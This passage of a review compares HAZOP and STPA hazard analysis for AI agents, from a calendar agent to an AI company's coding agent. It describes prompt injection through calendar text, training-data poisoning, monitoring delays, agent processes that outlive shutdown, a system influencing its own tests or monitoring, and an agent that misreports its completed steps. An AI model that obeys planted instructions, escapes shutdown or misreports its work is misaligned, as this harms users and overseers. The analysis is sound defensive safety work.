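In the last step, the analysts ask why a UCA might occur and how a hazard could arise even though the controller gave the right command. Leveson and Thomas warn against just listing causes such as "sensor failure", because a list doesn't show how several causes can combine. Each loss scenario should instead briefly explain how its causes lead to the hazard.

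*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) organises the search by assuming first that the feedback was correct and then that it was not. The leaked appointment, UCA-6, illustrates this.

In the first scenario, list_events had clearly marked the appointment as private, but the agent mentioned it anyway. The cause could be a flawed decision rule. Perhaps the agent's standing instructions tell it to give a reason for every change, without limiting what it may disclose. The agent could also have a wrong process model and write as if Bob could already see the user's whole calendar.

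The second explanation is hard to check in a language model. Leveson notes that conventional software may hold its process model in variables, which an engineer can inspect. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the prompt and whatever the network infers from it, and only the prompt is easy to read. An analyst can therefore say which false assumption would explain the email, but may not be able to tell whether the agent made that assumption.

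In another scenario, the agent receives inadequate feedback. The basic design does not require list_events to report whether an event is private, so the agent has to infer this from the title. That is easy for "STD treatment appointment" but would be harder for "Dr Lee, noon". Doshi and colleagues observe that the MCP standard has only minimal, optional labels for tools, and they want to require confidentiality labels.

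A hazard can also arise when the agent's command is correct but the system does not carry it out properly. For example, the agent might send an accurate notice about a confidential meeting to an attendee, and the mail system might deliver it to a mailbox that the attendee's whole team can read. The agent has not committed a UCA, but private details have reached the wrong people.

Reversing the UCA gives the constraint that the agent must not email details of an event to a recipient from whom the event is private. The scenarios show that, for this constraint to hold, event data should carry a privacy label, the standing instructions should not call for reasons, and each address should reach only one person. As in the HAZOP worksheet, a separate program should enforce the constraint.

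According to the Primer, the analysts can stop looking for causes as soon as they have found an effective remedy. For example, if a program filled in a fixed template with the meeting's name and new time, the email would not mention the clinic, whatever the model had assumed about Bob. Being able to stop early is useful when analyzing agents, since it is often impossible to say why a model chose particular words. However, an agent restricted to a template can no longer negotiate by email, which was one reason for using an agent.

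### Comparison with the HAZOP worksheet

Most of the eight problems in the HAZOP worksheet have a counterpart in STPA. The last two rows of this table were not in the worksheet.

| Problem | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| An email reveals the clinic appointment | AS WELL AS, applied to content | UCA-6 |
| Text in an event acts as an instruction | REVERSE, applied to authority | A loss scenario, if the analysts consider attackers |
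| The agent uses an outdated list of events | LATE, applied to timing | UCA-3, with late feedback as the cause |
| The agent changes the wrong event | OTHER THAN, applied to content | UCA-2 |
| The agent's own edit starts it again | MORE, applied to number | No type of UCA points directly to it |
| One attendee receives no email | LESS, applied to recipient | UCA-5 |
| The email goes out and the update then fails | BEFORE, applied to timing | UCA-7 |
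| The user approves an email without seeing it | PART OF, applied to content | UCA-10 |
| The administrator grants too much access | No node for the administrator | A UCA of the administrator |
| The design itself calls for a harmful message | Matches the intent, so not a deviation | A UCA, because it leads to a hazard |

This comparison favors STPA. The HAZOP worksheet used only eight of about 100 sensible prompts, and some of the others would have produced more of the entries that STPA found. For example, applying MORE to the agent's questions identifies the user who gets too many of them. The STPA also came second, so it could draw on the whole worksheet.

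HAZOP has a clear advantage with the agent that keeps restarting itself, because the guide word MORE prompts the team to consider repetition. In STPA, an analyst could record the problem as an update the agent makes when the user has edited nothing, but would have to think of that context first. The control structure hints at it by showing that both the user and the agent can edit the calendar.

Finding prompt injection takes some foresight in either method. The HAZOP team needed a parameter for authority. For STPA, Leveson and Thomas cover attackers by adding one question to the last step, about how someone could insert, falsify or intercept feedback. Their examples are false readings, such as a wrong wheel speed, that mislead the controller about the state of the process. A planted instruction instead turns feedback into a command. The diagram helps because it shows that the calendar has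 no authority over the agent, but the analysts still have to know that a language model may follow text from any source.

STPA does better when the design itself is at fault. The analysts compare the email with H-1 rather than with what the designers wanted, so they would flag the sentence about the clinic even if the designers had asked for an explanation in every email.

Leveson cites an industrial case of the same kind, a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. This gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the problem with less than half the people and in less than half the time. Jamal and colleagues concluded that the HAZOP had not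 adequately considered weaknesses in the intended design of the automation, including missing logic. This is one incident at one plant, but the explanation fits how the two methods work.

STPA also includes the administrator, whom the HAZOP nodes left out. To build the control structure, the analyst asks who has authority over each part, and the administrator has authority over the agent's permissions. An STPA analyst who drew the boundary just above the user would also miss the administrator.

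STPA also starts with fewer questions. Three commands and four types of unsafe control action make 12 cells, compared with HAZOP's 100 or so prompts. Twenty tools would need at most 80 cells, compared with 1,210 prompts. Combinations of tools don't need separate cells, because what the agent has already read can be part of a command's context. For H-1, the analysts can consider only the few tools that can pass information to someone. But STPA shifts much of the work to identifying contexts, which multiply quickly, without a fixed list of guide words to suggest them.

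The two methods also differ in what people must write down first, which is a list of losses for STPA and a design intent for HAZOP. If the analysts had listed only missed meetings and unwanted changes as losses, H-1 would not exist, and the email about the clinic would not count as unsafe anywhere in the STPA. HAZOP would probably have exposed the leak even with a crude design intent.

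## What did HAZOP and STPA find in earlier machine-learning systems?

Engineers were adapting HAZOP and STPA to machine learning before AI agents came into wide use. A machine-learning program learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. This makes both methods awkward to apply, because they require someone to explain what each part of a system does. Analysts have added nodes, guide words and diagrams to address this, but they have rarely compared the hazards they found with what later went wrong.

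### A neural network in the HAZOP worksheet

If a HAZOP team treats a learned component as just one more node, it will learn little about why the component fails. Qi and colleagues ran into this problem with their underwater vehicle, which must find and enter a dock. A neural network detects objects in the camera images, and other software uses the results to plan a path. The standard guide words worked for the vehicle as a whole. When the analysts applied NO to the data flow from the camera, they found that the current could push the vehicle off course, and they proposed acoustic guidance as a backup. They also listed misclassification by the network as a possible cause of a crash, but at this level they had no node for how the network was built.

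Their method, HILLS, therefore has three levels: the vehicle (three nodes), the network's development (six nodes, including data collection and labelling) and the network's interior (two nodes). Qi and colleagues gave some guide words new meanings. MORE and LESS refer to amounts of data, and PART OF refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also added WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, INCAPABLE (for data that people cannot label) and PERTURBED (for data that an attacker has altered).

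Analysis at the development level produced usable findings. Applying the guide word WRONG to labels raised the possibility that people had mislabelled the training images, and led to a check on the labels. Considering attacks raised the possibility of data poisoning, in which someone contaminates the training data, and led to a check on where the data came from. The rows for the network's interior are less helpful. For imprecise feature extraction, they list too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy, which could apply to almost any network.

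Qi and colleagues also tried to link the levels through shared guide words, so that "no localisation" by the network might explain "no action" by the vehicle. They concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective and that the link works only if the analysts happen to choose the same words. They did not compare their worksheet with failures of a real vehicle.

Many companies that deploy AI agents could not fill in the two lower levels at all, because they use a supplier's model and never see its training data.

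### A guide word from a fatal accident

A driverless car makes decisions from an internal model of its surroundings, and its decision-making software has nothing else to check that model against. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, looked for ways the model could differ from the real surroundings. They reinterpreted HAZOP's standard guide words. NO means that the software misses something, AS WELL AS means that it detects something that isn't there, and OTHER THAN means that it mistakes one thing for another, as when a Tesla identified the moon as an amber traffic light. They dropped BEFORE and AFTER because the contents of the model matter more than the order in which the software identified them. They added INTERMITTENT for an object that the software identifies, loses and identifies again.

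The new word came from experience with real malfunctions. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had reclassified her repeatedly in the preceding seconds and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. The changing labels would have mattered less if the software had kept that record, so an analyst who records an INTERMITTENT deviation also has to know what the next component does with it.

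Molloy and McDermid applied their guide words to functions such as lane centring and cruise control. In one row, applying REVERSE to the distance to the vehicle ahead gives a physically impossible value, so the software must detect and reject such values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, at least partly because it failed to respond to impossible values, so the requirement is worth writing down even though it may seem obvious.

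Their guide words fit the reported malfunctions well, but this is weak evidence for the method because they chose the words with those malfunctions in mind. A fairer test would use failures that happened after they finalized the list. They had started trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

### Safeguards that fail together

Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, went further and estimated whether the safeguards in a worksheet would be enough. He works for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, though his paper does not necessarily reflect its policy. His example is a small factory vehicle that carries materials between machines without following wires or tracks. A learned program sets its steering and speed using cameras and laser sensors.

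His new guide words include MISINTERPRETATION, OVERCONFIDENCE and DRIFT. The worksheet's example of MISINTERPRETATION is a vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Its example of OVERCONFIDENCE is a vehicle that overestimates its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre. DRIFT covers performance that declines over time, for instance because the factory no longer resembles the one in the training data.

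Chambers makes the estimate with layer of protection analysis, a standard technique in the process industries. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. In his example, drift causes a navigation error 0.1 times a year, and four safeguards are meant to keep that error from ending in a collision.

| Safeguard | Probability of failure when needed | Is it independent? |
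|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies and puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | Doubtful if it learned from data similar to the main program's |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on an operator who may be tired or slow |
| A second collision-avoidance system, based on laser sensing | 0.01 | More so, because its sensor and algorithm are different |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the software, but an operator has to press it |

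The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one collision in a million years. The target was one in 100,000 years, so the design appears to be ten times safer than required.

This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that engineers cannot assume this, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. The effect of shared failures can be calculated from his figures. If the anomaly detector learned from the same data as the main program and misses the same errors, it adds no protection, and the frequency rises to once in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. The override and the stop button both need an attentive operator. If an operator who misses the chance to override the vehicle also fails to press the button, the frequency rises to once in 10,000 years, ten times the target.

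An analyst could easily make a similar mistake when a second language model checks an AI agent's emails. If the two models were trained on similar text, a sentence that causes an error in one may well cause the same error in the other. An ordinary program that compares the recipients with the attendee list is less likely to share the error.

Chambers describes his worksheets as conceptual, and he gives no collision records to support the probabilities.

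### Does a new guide word discover anything?

General guide words such as NO and REVERSE require the team to supply the knowledge itself, and it may think of a failure that nobody has listed before. DRIFT and OVERCONFIDENCE are specialists' existing names for familiar machine-learning problems. A team that writes DRIFT in its worksheet may learn that drift could affect this particular vehicle, but it hasn't discovered a new kind of failure.

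Several of the new words also come close to old ones.

| New guide word | Proposed by | Nearest standard guide word |
|---|---|---|
| INTERMITTENT | Molloy and McDermid | NO, at some moments only |
| WRONG | Qi and colleagues | OTHER THAN |
| INCOMPLETE | Qi and colleagues | PART OF |
| PERTURBED | Qi and colleagues | None, since it names a cause |
| MISINTERPRETATION | Chambers | OTHER THAN, applied to what the software perceives |
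| OVERCONFIDENCE | Chambers | MORE, applied to the software's confidence |
| DRIFT | Chambers | None for gradual change |

Molloy and McDermid accept that INTERMITTENT could be a special case of NO, but they keep it because a separate guide word encourages the team to consider such cases. This is reasonable, because a team that has already written "the software misses the pedestrian" may well move on without considering whether the software could detect her again and then lose her a second time.

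An older study suggests that general guide words can cover a fairly wide range of problems. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision, the extraction of information from images. It followed light from its source, via the objects in a scene, to the camera and the algorithm, and combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words. The 884 combinations took a year to work through and produced 947 entries. Three years before the accident in Tempe, the list already had a guide word for effects that are irregular in time. But the paper's example was a light that fails at random, and we can't know whether a team using the list would have thought of a pedestrian whose label keeps changing.

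Zendel and colleagues also checked their list against measured errors, which the other HAZOP studies discussed here did not do. They used stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances from a pair of images. Evaluators marked the areas of test images that contained a listed hazard, such as a surface without texture. The researchers then ran six algorithms on three sets of images and counted the points where the result was clearly wrong. The error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

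This is good evidence that the listed hazards cause trouble. It can't be used to estimate how many hazards the list is missing, because the evaluators marked only those on it. The six algorithms were also conventional and hand-designed, and a neural network might struggle with different images.

The same study is the best evidence that a checklist can help even if it only records what people already know. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision. They then searched the three image sets, which researchers commonly used for testing, and found only 34, 57 and 76 of these hazards in them. An expert could have recognised any of the missing hazards, yet researchers had been testing their algorithms on image sets that each lacked most of the 289.

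Molloy and McDermid point out that the malfunctions in their examples had reached vehicles in use, in answer to a related objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway. They take civil aviation as their model, where engineers start from lists of well-known hazards and extend them for unusual designs. For example, the Airbus A380's landing gear has steerable wheels, unlike the freely swivelling wheels on many large airliners, so its engineers also have to consider a landing with the wheels out of line.

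A checklist would be useful for the calendar agent too. A team that has never heard of prompt injection might discover it by applying the guide word PERTURBED to the calendar's contents, but could still think only of false dates and overlook planted instructions. A guide word such as INSTRUCTION would lead the team directly to planted instructions, but probably to little else. Each extra guide word adds 25 prompts to that agent's worksheet, so a team can't add one for every incident it reads about.

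The discussion that a guide word starts may matter more than the word itself. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) developed X-HAZOP, a family of methods that includes one for ethical hazards. It compares a system with what its users expect, so it can flag behaviour that the designers intended. Five people tried it on an assistive robot and identified hazards that the usual lists omit, including the erosion of the user's confidence, which they found using the ordinary guide word MORE. All five considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. Menon and Rainer present the workshop as a proof of concept and had no comparison group that held a discussion without guide words.

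### STPA and the people around the model

STPA analysts have changed their method less. They have mostly considered more kinds of losses and people, which suits a method that already treats people and organisations as controllers.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA and SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP, to analyse their prototype robot, which supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. SHARD has only five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value), and the team used it for technical and procedural deviations. They reserved STPA for mistakes by the radiographer or the patient, such as taking the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable. Many of the hazards involved bad timing or a misread system state rather than a broken part. The team responded with requirements such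 as a waiting period after each change of posture. Because they used the two methods for different kinds of problem, their results can't show which one finds more hazards.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, extended STPA to cover the people who build a model. They analysed a system in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser for diabetics and an image generator that artists use to make storyboards. The models ranged from linear regression to large neural networks. The four steps of STPA needed few changes. The losses they considered included injury and the loss of privacy, creativity and diversity. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different stages of development or use.

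The sepsis warning system is supposed to raise the alarm before doctors suspect an infection. Rismani and colleagues found that the people preparing the data could select a variable that already reflects the doctors' suspicions. A model trained on it would probably do well in tests and then tell doctors what they already suspected. An analyst who examined only the finished model could easily miss this, but a diagram of the development process includes the choice of variables as a control action to be analyzed like any other.

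The diagrams also depend on rules outside the software. The warning system belongs above doctors in the diagram only if the hospital requires them to use its warnings, because only then does it constrain their decisions. For the image generator, the analysts noticed that developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, with no channel for reporting problems back to that group.

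Rismani and colleagues compared their results with published research and experts' views, but not with a record of failures. They acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the outcome and that joint decisions are hard to describe as commands and feedback. They also had trouble drawing a boundary around the model itself, because its developers don't control what it learns and sometimes don't understand it.

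Widening the analysis can also make it unmanageable. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner studied an app that recommends hiking trails. The app is the closest of these systems to an AI agent, because it uses a language model to look up trails through an outside service. The researchers used another language model to help with the analysis and identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, which is still about five times the maximum that the *STPA Handbook* recommends.

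Some of the 50 hazards are useful. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of them without such an analysis, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Others are less useful. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing feature, which presupposes a particular remedy when there could be other ways to monitor the app.

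Hong and colleagues designed new controls for only three of the 50 hazards. They then applied STPA's last two steps to these controls and found that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a monthly check-in with the operator. The language model produced its suggestions in minutes for less than two dollars, but people still had to decide which ones mattered. The paper argues for a way of working and does not compare the hazards with the app's actual failures.

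### Splitting up a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The result is a policy, often a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Such a network is hard to analyze with STPA because it has no separate parts for avoiding obstacles and landing, which an analyst could otherwise show in a diagram.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) got around this by dividing the mission instead of the network. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained one policy for the whole flight, then evaluated it separately on three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. For each phase, they treated the required behaviour as the control action. They identified four unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance: the drone fails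 to avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly.

An analyst could have written these four without knowing anything about this drone. The more specific findings came from simulations in which the researchers varied the wind and the obstacles.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate in avoiding the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
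| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, the rate also fell to 90% when the researchers replaced a single tree with a group of three. They attributed most of these failures to avoidance commands that were too weak or too strong. They had used STPA to identify which behaviour to isolate and to define what counted as unsafe, but it was the tests that revealed the conditions under which the unsafe behaviour occurred.

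The evidence doesn't support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Each success rate appears to rest on about 20 simulated flights, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres on flights in still air. The researchers counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash, but their list of hazards includes such near misses.

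They then revised the training, adding stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not reported whether the new policy flies better, and they did all the work in simulation.

An analyst could also divide the calendar agent's task into phases and test each one without knowing how the model generates text, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed phases.

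## What has STPA found in deployments of AI agents?

STPA can analyse an agent that has no fixed phases without dividing up the agent's task, because it can examine the agent's relations with the people who instruct it, watch it and can switch it off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci et al.) analyses these relations for an AI company whose engineers use an agent to write software. Other researchers have turned hazards into rules that a program can enforce, or collected prompts for finding causes.

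### A coding agent inside an AI company

The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from laws and from AI developers' published documents on their safety policies, models and monitoring. Its agent can run commands on the company's computers and change the codebase, which is the shared collection of the company's programs. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

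They considered HAZOP but decided against it because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial situations. The objection about intent is fair for an agent with a command line, but weaker for the commands people give the agent, because an order to stop has an obvious intent. They did not try HAZOP, so we can't tell from the study what HAZOP would have missed.

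The six losses are all losses to the company: proprietary information, adherence to its ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over its infrastructure or code. The analysis concentrates on proprietary information and human control. The list omits injury to outsiders because Carlucci and colleagues treat it as a loss to society, one level above the company. If the agent damaged a hospital's computers, the analysis would therefore cover only any resulting lawsuit or bad publicity for the company.

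For each of the eight hazards, they wrote one constraint for preventing it, one for detecting and ending it, and one for recovering after a loss. The table gives the constraint for detecting and ending each hazard.

| Hazard | What must happen if it occurs |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Revoke the excess before the agent uses it |
| The agent's output enters the codebase without an effective independent check | Flag the output and stop it spreading until someone has verified it |
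| Critical monitoring data reaches people only through automated filters | Give them the unfiltered data |
| The safeguards do not match what the model can actually do | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| The agent has a task beyond those it has been validated for | Halt the task or supervise it more closely |
| The agent acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
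| The system has influenced its own tests, monitoring tools or training data | Quarantine the affected material until people have replaced it from independent sources |
| Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Restore the means of shutdown before the agent continues |

The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security oversight team can shut the agent down or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer can shut it down, instruct it, and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands. The analysts derived 22 unsafe control actions from these seven actions.

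One of them is the oversight team shutting the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues give two possible reasons for the delay. The team may see the danger but wait too long for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue between the monitoring system and the team. The second is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that reviews a session after it has ended, and the published delay before a person sees a flagged case was about 30 minutes. Some sessions last for hours or a whole day, so a warning could come too late for even a working stop button to help.

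HAZOP's guide word LATE would have led to the same deviation. STPA's last step adds a more organised search for causes, including slow approval procedures, which a team looking for technical faults might overlook. The links to hazards are less careful, because the table connects the late shutdown to three hazards but not to an agent that acts faster than its overseers, which is surely the closest.

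To find causes, the analysts had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios. These proved too detailed to use, so another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. Some types, such as "expertise gap" and "diffusion of responsibility", would fit almost any organisation. Others are specific enough for a company to test on its own system:

- An engineer reduces the agent's permissions, but a credential issued earlier still works.
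- Someone shuts the agent down, but a process that it started keeps running.
- The shutdown interrupts an operation that has deleted the old data and not yet written the new.

### Missing controllers and gradual drift

Carlucci and colleagues also used two companion methods. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts examine a written description of how a system should operate to identify who is responsible for each control and what feedback that person gets. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the team compiled one from the public documents and recorded what was missing.

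The analysis found about 50 gaps. The documents cover monitoring, code review and sandboxes at length, but contain much less about who maintains them. They don't name anyone responsible for maintaining the policy on the agent's access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model when confidence in it drops, or reporting incidents to the regulator. They describe a list of commands that the agent may run without approval, but not who decides what goes on the list. Reviewers check code changes one at a time, so a loosening of the rules as a whole may go unnoticed.

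The documents also leave open who can pull back a model already in use. The study reports a broader gap, in which a named officer can widen a model's deployment by allowing internal use before a full audit, but no named person can narrow it. However, according to the study's own table, the same officer makes decisions that can restrict deployment.

These gaps are in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have filled them internally. Outsiders still have good reason to ask about the risk assessments and their quarterly summaries, because California law requires both.

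The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that arises when all the controls work as designed but everyday variations combine. It produced four patterns.

The broadest problem is the gradual weakening of every safeguard at once. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the safeguards weaken together because all the decisions respond to the same pressure to get work done. A new model can also make monitoring less effective overnight if the company tuned it to the old model.

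The other two patterns concern how people judge the agent's work. Over months, the agent's code accumulates in the codebase, including in the tests and documentation that define what normal code looks like. Any systematic bias the agent has then becomes part of the standards that should expose it. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Giving them more time would not necessarily help, because careful reviewers read the explanation too.

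The analysts discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. This makes the remaining four more credible. However, FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and the analysts had only published accounts of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

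### From a hazard to an enforceable rule

Many of the coding agent's constraints still need a person or a program to enforce them. Doshi and colleagues went further with the calendar agent and wrote rules that a separate program could check before each tool call.

The analysis began with the two requirements already used in the HAZOP worksheet: emails must include only essential details, and attendees must be notified promptly. A program cannot check these requirements as written because words such as "essential" and "promptly" need interpretation.

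The first requirement became a rule about data flow. All details of an event are private from people who do not attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must exclude whatever is private from its recipient. The attendee list determines who may see "Dr Lee, noon", so the rule does not rely on a model to judge whether the entry is sensitive. The rule has to cover derived information because models paraphrase. An email telling a non-attendee "He has to see a doctor" would break the rule even if those words appear nowhere in the calendar.

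That part is also the hardest to enforce. After list_events has put the whole calendar into the prompt, anything the model writes could draw on the clinic appointment, so a strict program would have to block every email. One remedy in the HAZOP worksheet would avoid this by hiding other events from the model while it writes.

The second requirement became a rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every update. The paper proposes four tiers for applying both rules without asking the user about everything.

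| Tier | What the program does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data may not flow into send_email |
| Require | Insists on a further action | Each attendee must get an email after an update |
| Allow | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no approval |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

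Besides confidentiality labels, Doshi and colleagues would require labels for each tool's capabilities and for how far its output can be trusted. The program could then block any flow from private data to a tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A wrong label would make the rule fail, so they suggest that companies use trusted vendors or require certified labels.

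The paper tests the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. The model contains the tools, messages, labels and a definition of a private leak. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that ends in a leak. It quickly found such sequences when the model left out the rules, but found none when the rules were included. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving an event and emailing the participants.

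This shows that the rules are consistent and still let the agent work, but not that they would hold in practice, because no language model was involved and the labels were assumed to be correct. A program to enforce the rules on a running agent was still future work.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA freely, going from losses to harmful behaviours and requirements without publishing a table of unsafe control actions. A column for unsafe timing in such a table might have exposed the ordering rule's problem with failed updates.

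*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) raises a different objection, that safety rules derived with STPA require someone to list the hazards at design time. It proposes instead checking each action against the system's live state before the action takes effect. This would help when the calendar has changed since the agent last read it. But someone still has to decide which conditions to check, and a hazard analysis is one way to find them.

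### Rules on running agents

Some of the same researchers have since applied such rules to real agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of test tasks, for customer service, a car voice assistant, and an electronic medical records assistant. The medical tasks had no safety policy, so the researchers had a language model write 50 requirements and then used an automated form of STPA to add more.

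STPA produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers drew a random sample of 205, had a language model merge them, and sampled again, leaving 38 requirements. No expert chose among them, which kept the researchers' preferences out of the selection but also meant that a serious hazard was no more likely to be selected than a trivial one. Of the 88 requirements in the combined policy, 31 were out of scope, for example because the agent could not fulfil them or because the model had invented a capability that the tools lacked.

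Across all three sets, ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 in-scope requirements, or 74%. Most of the 93 needed a simple check, such as making sure a flight has not departed when the agent tries to cancel it. Only five needed the more elaborate methods that track data flows or the order of calls. Both of the calendar agent's rules need such methods, so it may be a harder case than one would expect from an agent with three tools.

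With the checks, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because they learned what was wrong when a check refused an action and could try again.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, reexamined the medical runs. Hong and colleagues had reported that the checks reduced the share of unsafe runs from 23% to zero, and from 62% to zero when prompts were designed to manipulate the agent. However, those zeros count only violations of the 23 rules that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. Mondl and colleagues used a language model to translate more of the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and replayed the recorded runs. The agent had tried to change a record in 86 of the 300 ordinary runs with checks, and the wider rules would have blocked 85 of them.

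Either the agents were breaking the uncoded rules almost every time, or the wider rules are too strict to work under. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Unlike a recording, a live agent could have done both after a refusal and then continued. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered but did not test whether the agent could still do its job. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so it could not yet enforce the calendar agent's ordering rule.

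The zeros could easily mislead a reader who did not know how many rules lay behind them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which discusses the accident model behind STPA, warns that an analysis is valid only within its own frame. The more detailed the frame, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes is safe.

### Prompts for finding causes

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which AI could make each part of a control loop fail. STPA lacks guide words, and the list is meant to make up for that in systems that contain AI.

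Some of their prompts concern the people in charge, who may be unwilling to switch off a system because their business depends on it, or may relax a safeguard after a year without incidents, even though this was mostly luck. Other prompts concern what those people believe about the AI. It is dangerous for them to overestimate its abilities, because they will rely on it for tasks it can't do, or to underestimate them, because the safeguards will be too weak. The list also includes deception, although Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to address alignment.

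The prompts were tried on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of what it has and hasn't flagged, and can update it or take it out of service. The unsafe control actions are predictable. The controllers leave a poorly performing agent running, change it needlessly, act too late, or put it back into service when they wrongly believe it is safe.

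In one causal scenario, a controller adds one keyword, and the agent's accuracy drops on unrelated conversations. In another, the agency takes weeks to approve an update, and by then the plotters have changed their code words. In a third, the agent stops flagging a term because it causes too many false alarms. The controllers see only that the agent has disobeyed, so they force it to flag the term again, which overwhelms the staff who read the flags.

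The stated loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The analysis mentions innocent people who come under suspicion only briefly, although such a system would often raise false alarms. Barrett and colleagues report that many of their prompts applied to the case, but they wrote both the prompts and the case, and they did not compare the result with an analysis done without the prompts. The prompts also cover only a human in charge of a system that contains AI, so they would help with the user's control over the calendar agent but not with the agent's control over the calendar.

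*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety-case scenario and concluded that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) took twelve well-known causes of human error from existing research and looked for an equivalent of each in AI agents. Industries such as aviation accept that people make mistakes and design the surrounding system to catch them. They argue that we should treat agents the same way, instead of relying on training alone to make them behave.

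Some of the comparisons are useful. Fatigue corresponds to a prompt that has grown too long for the agent to keep track of its safety instructions. Pressure corresponds to an agent that carries out two of five steps and reports all five as done. The calendar agent could fail in the same way by telling the user that it has notified everyone when it has not, which is easy to overlook. Other comparisons do little more than rename the problem, such as "lack of resources" for an agent without access to the right software.

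The paper's proposed safeguards include tools that accept only a narrow range of inputs, and a planning step in which the agent considers what would happen if an action failed. The paper proposes research and contains no worked STPA or test of the safeguards.

### Failures between agents

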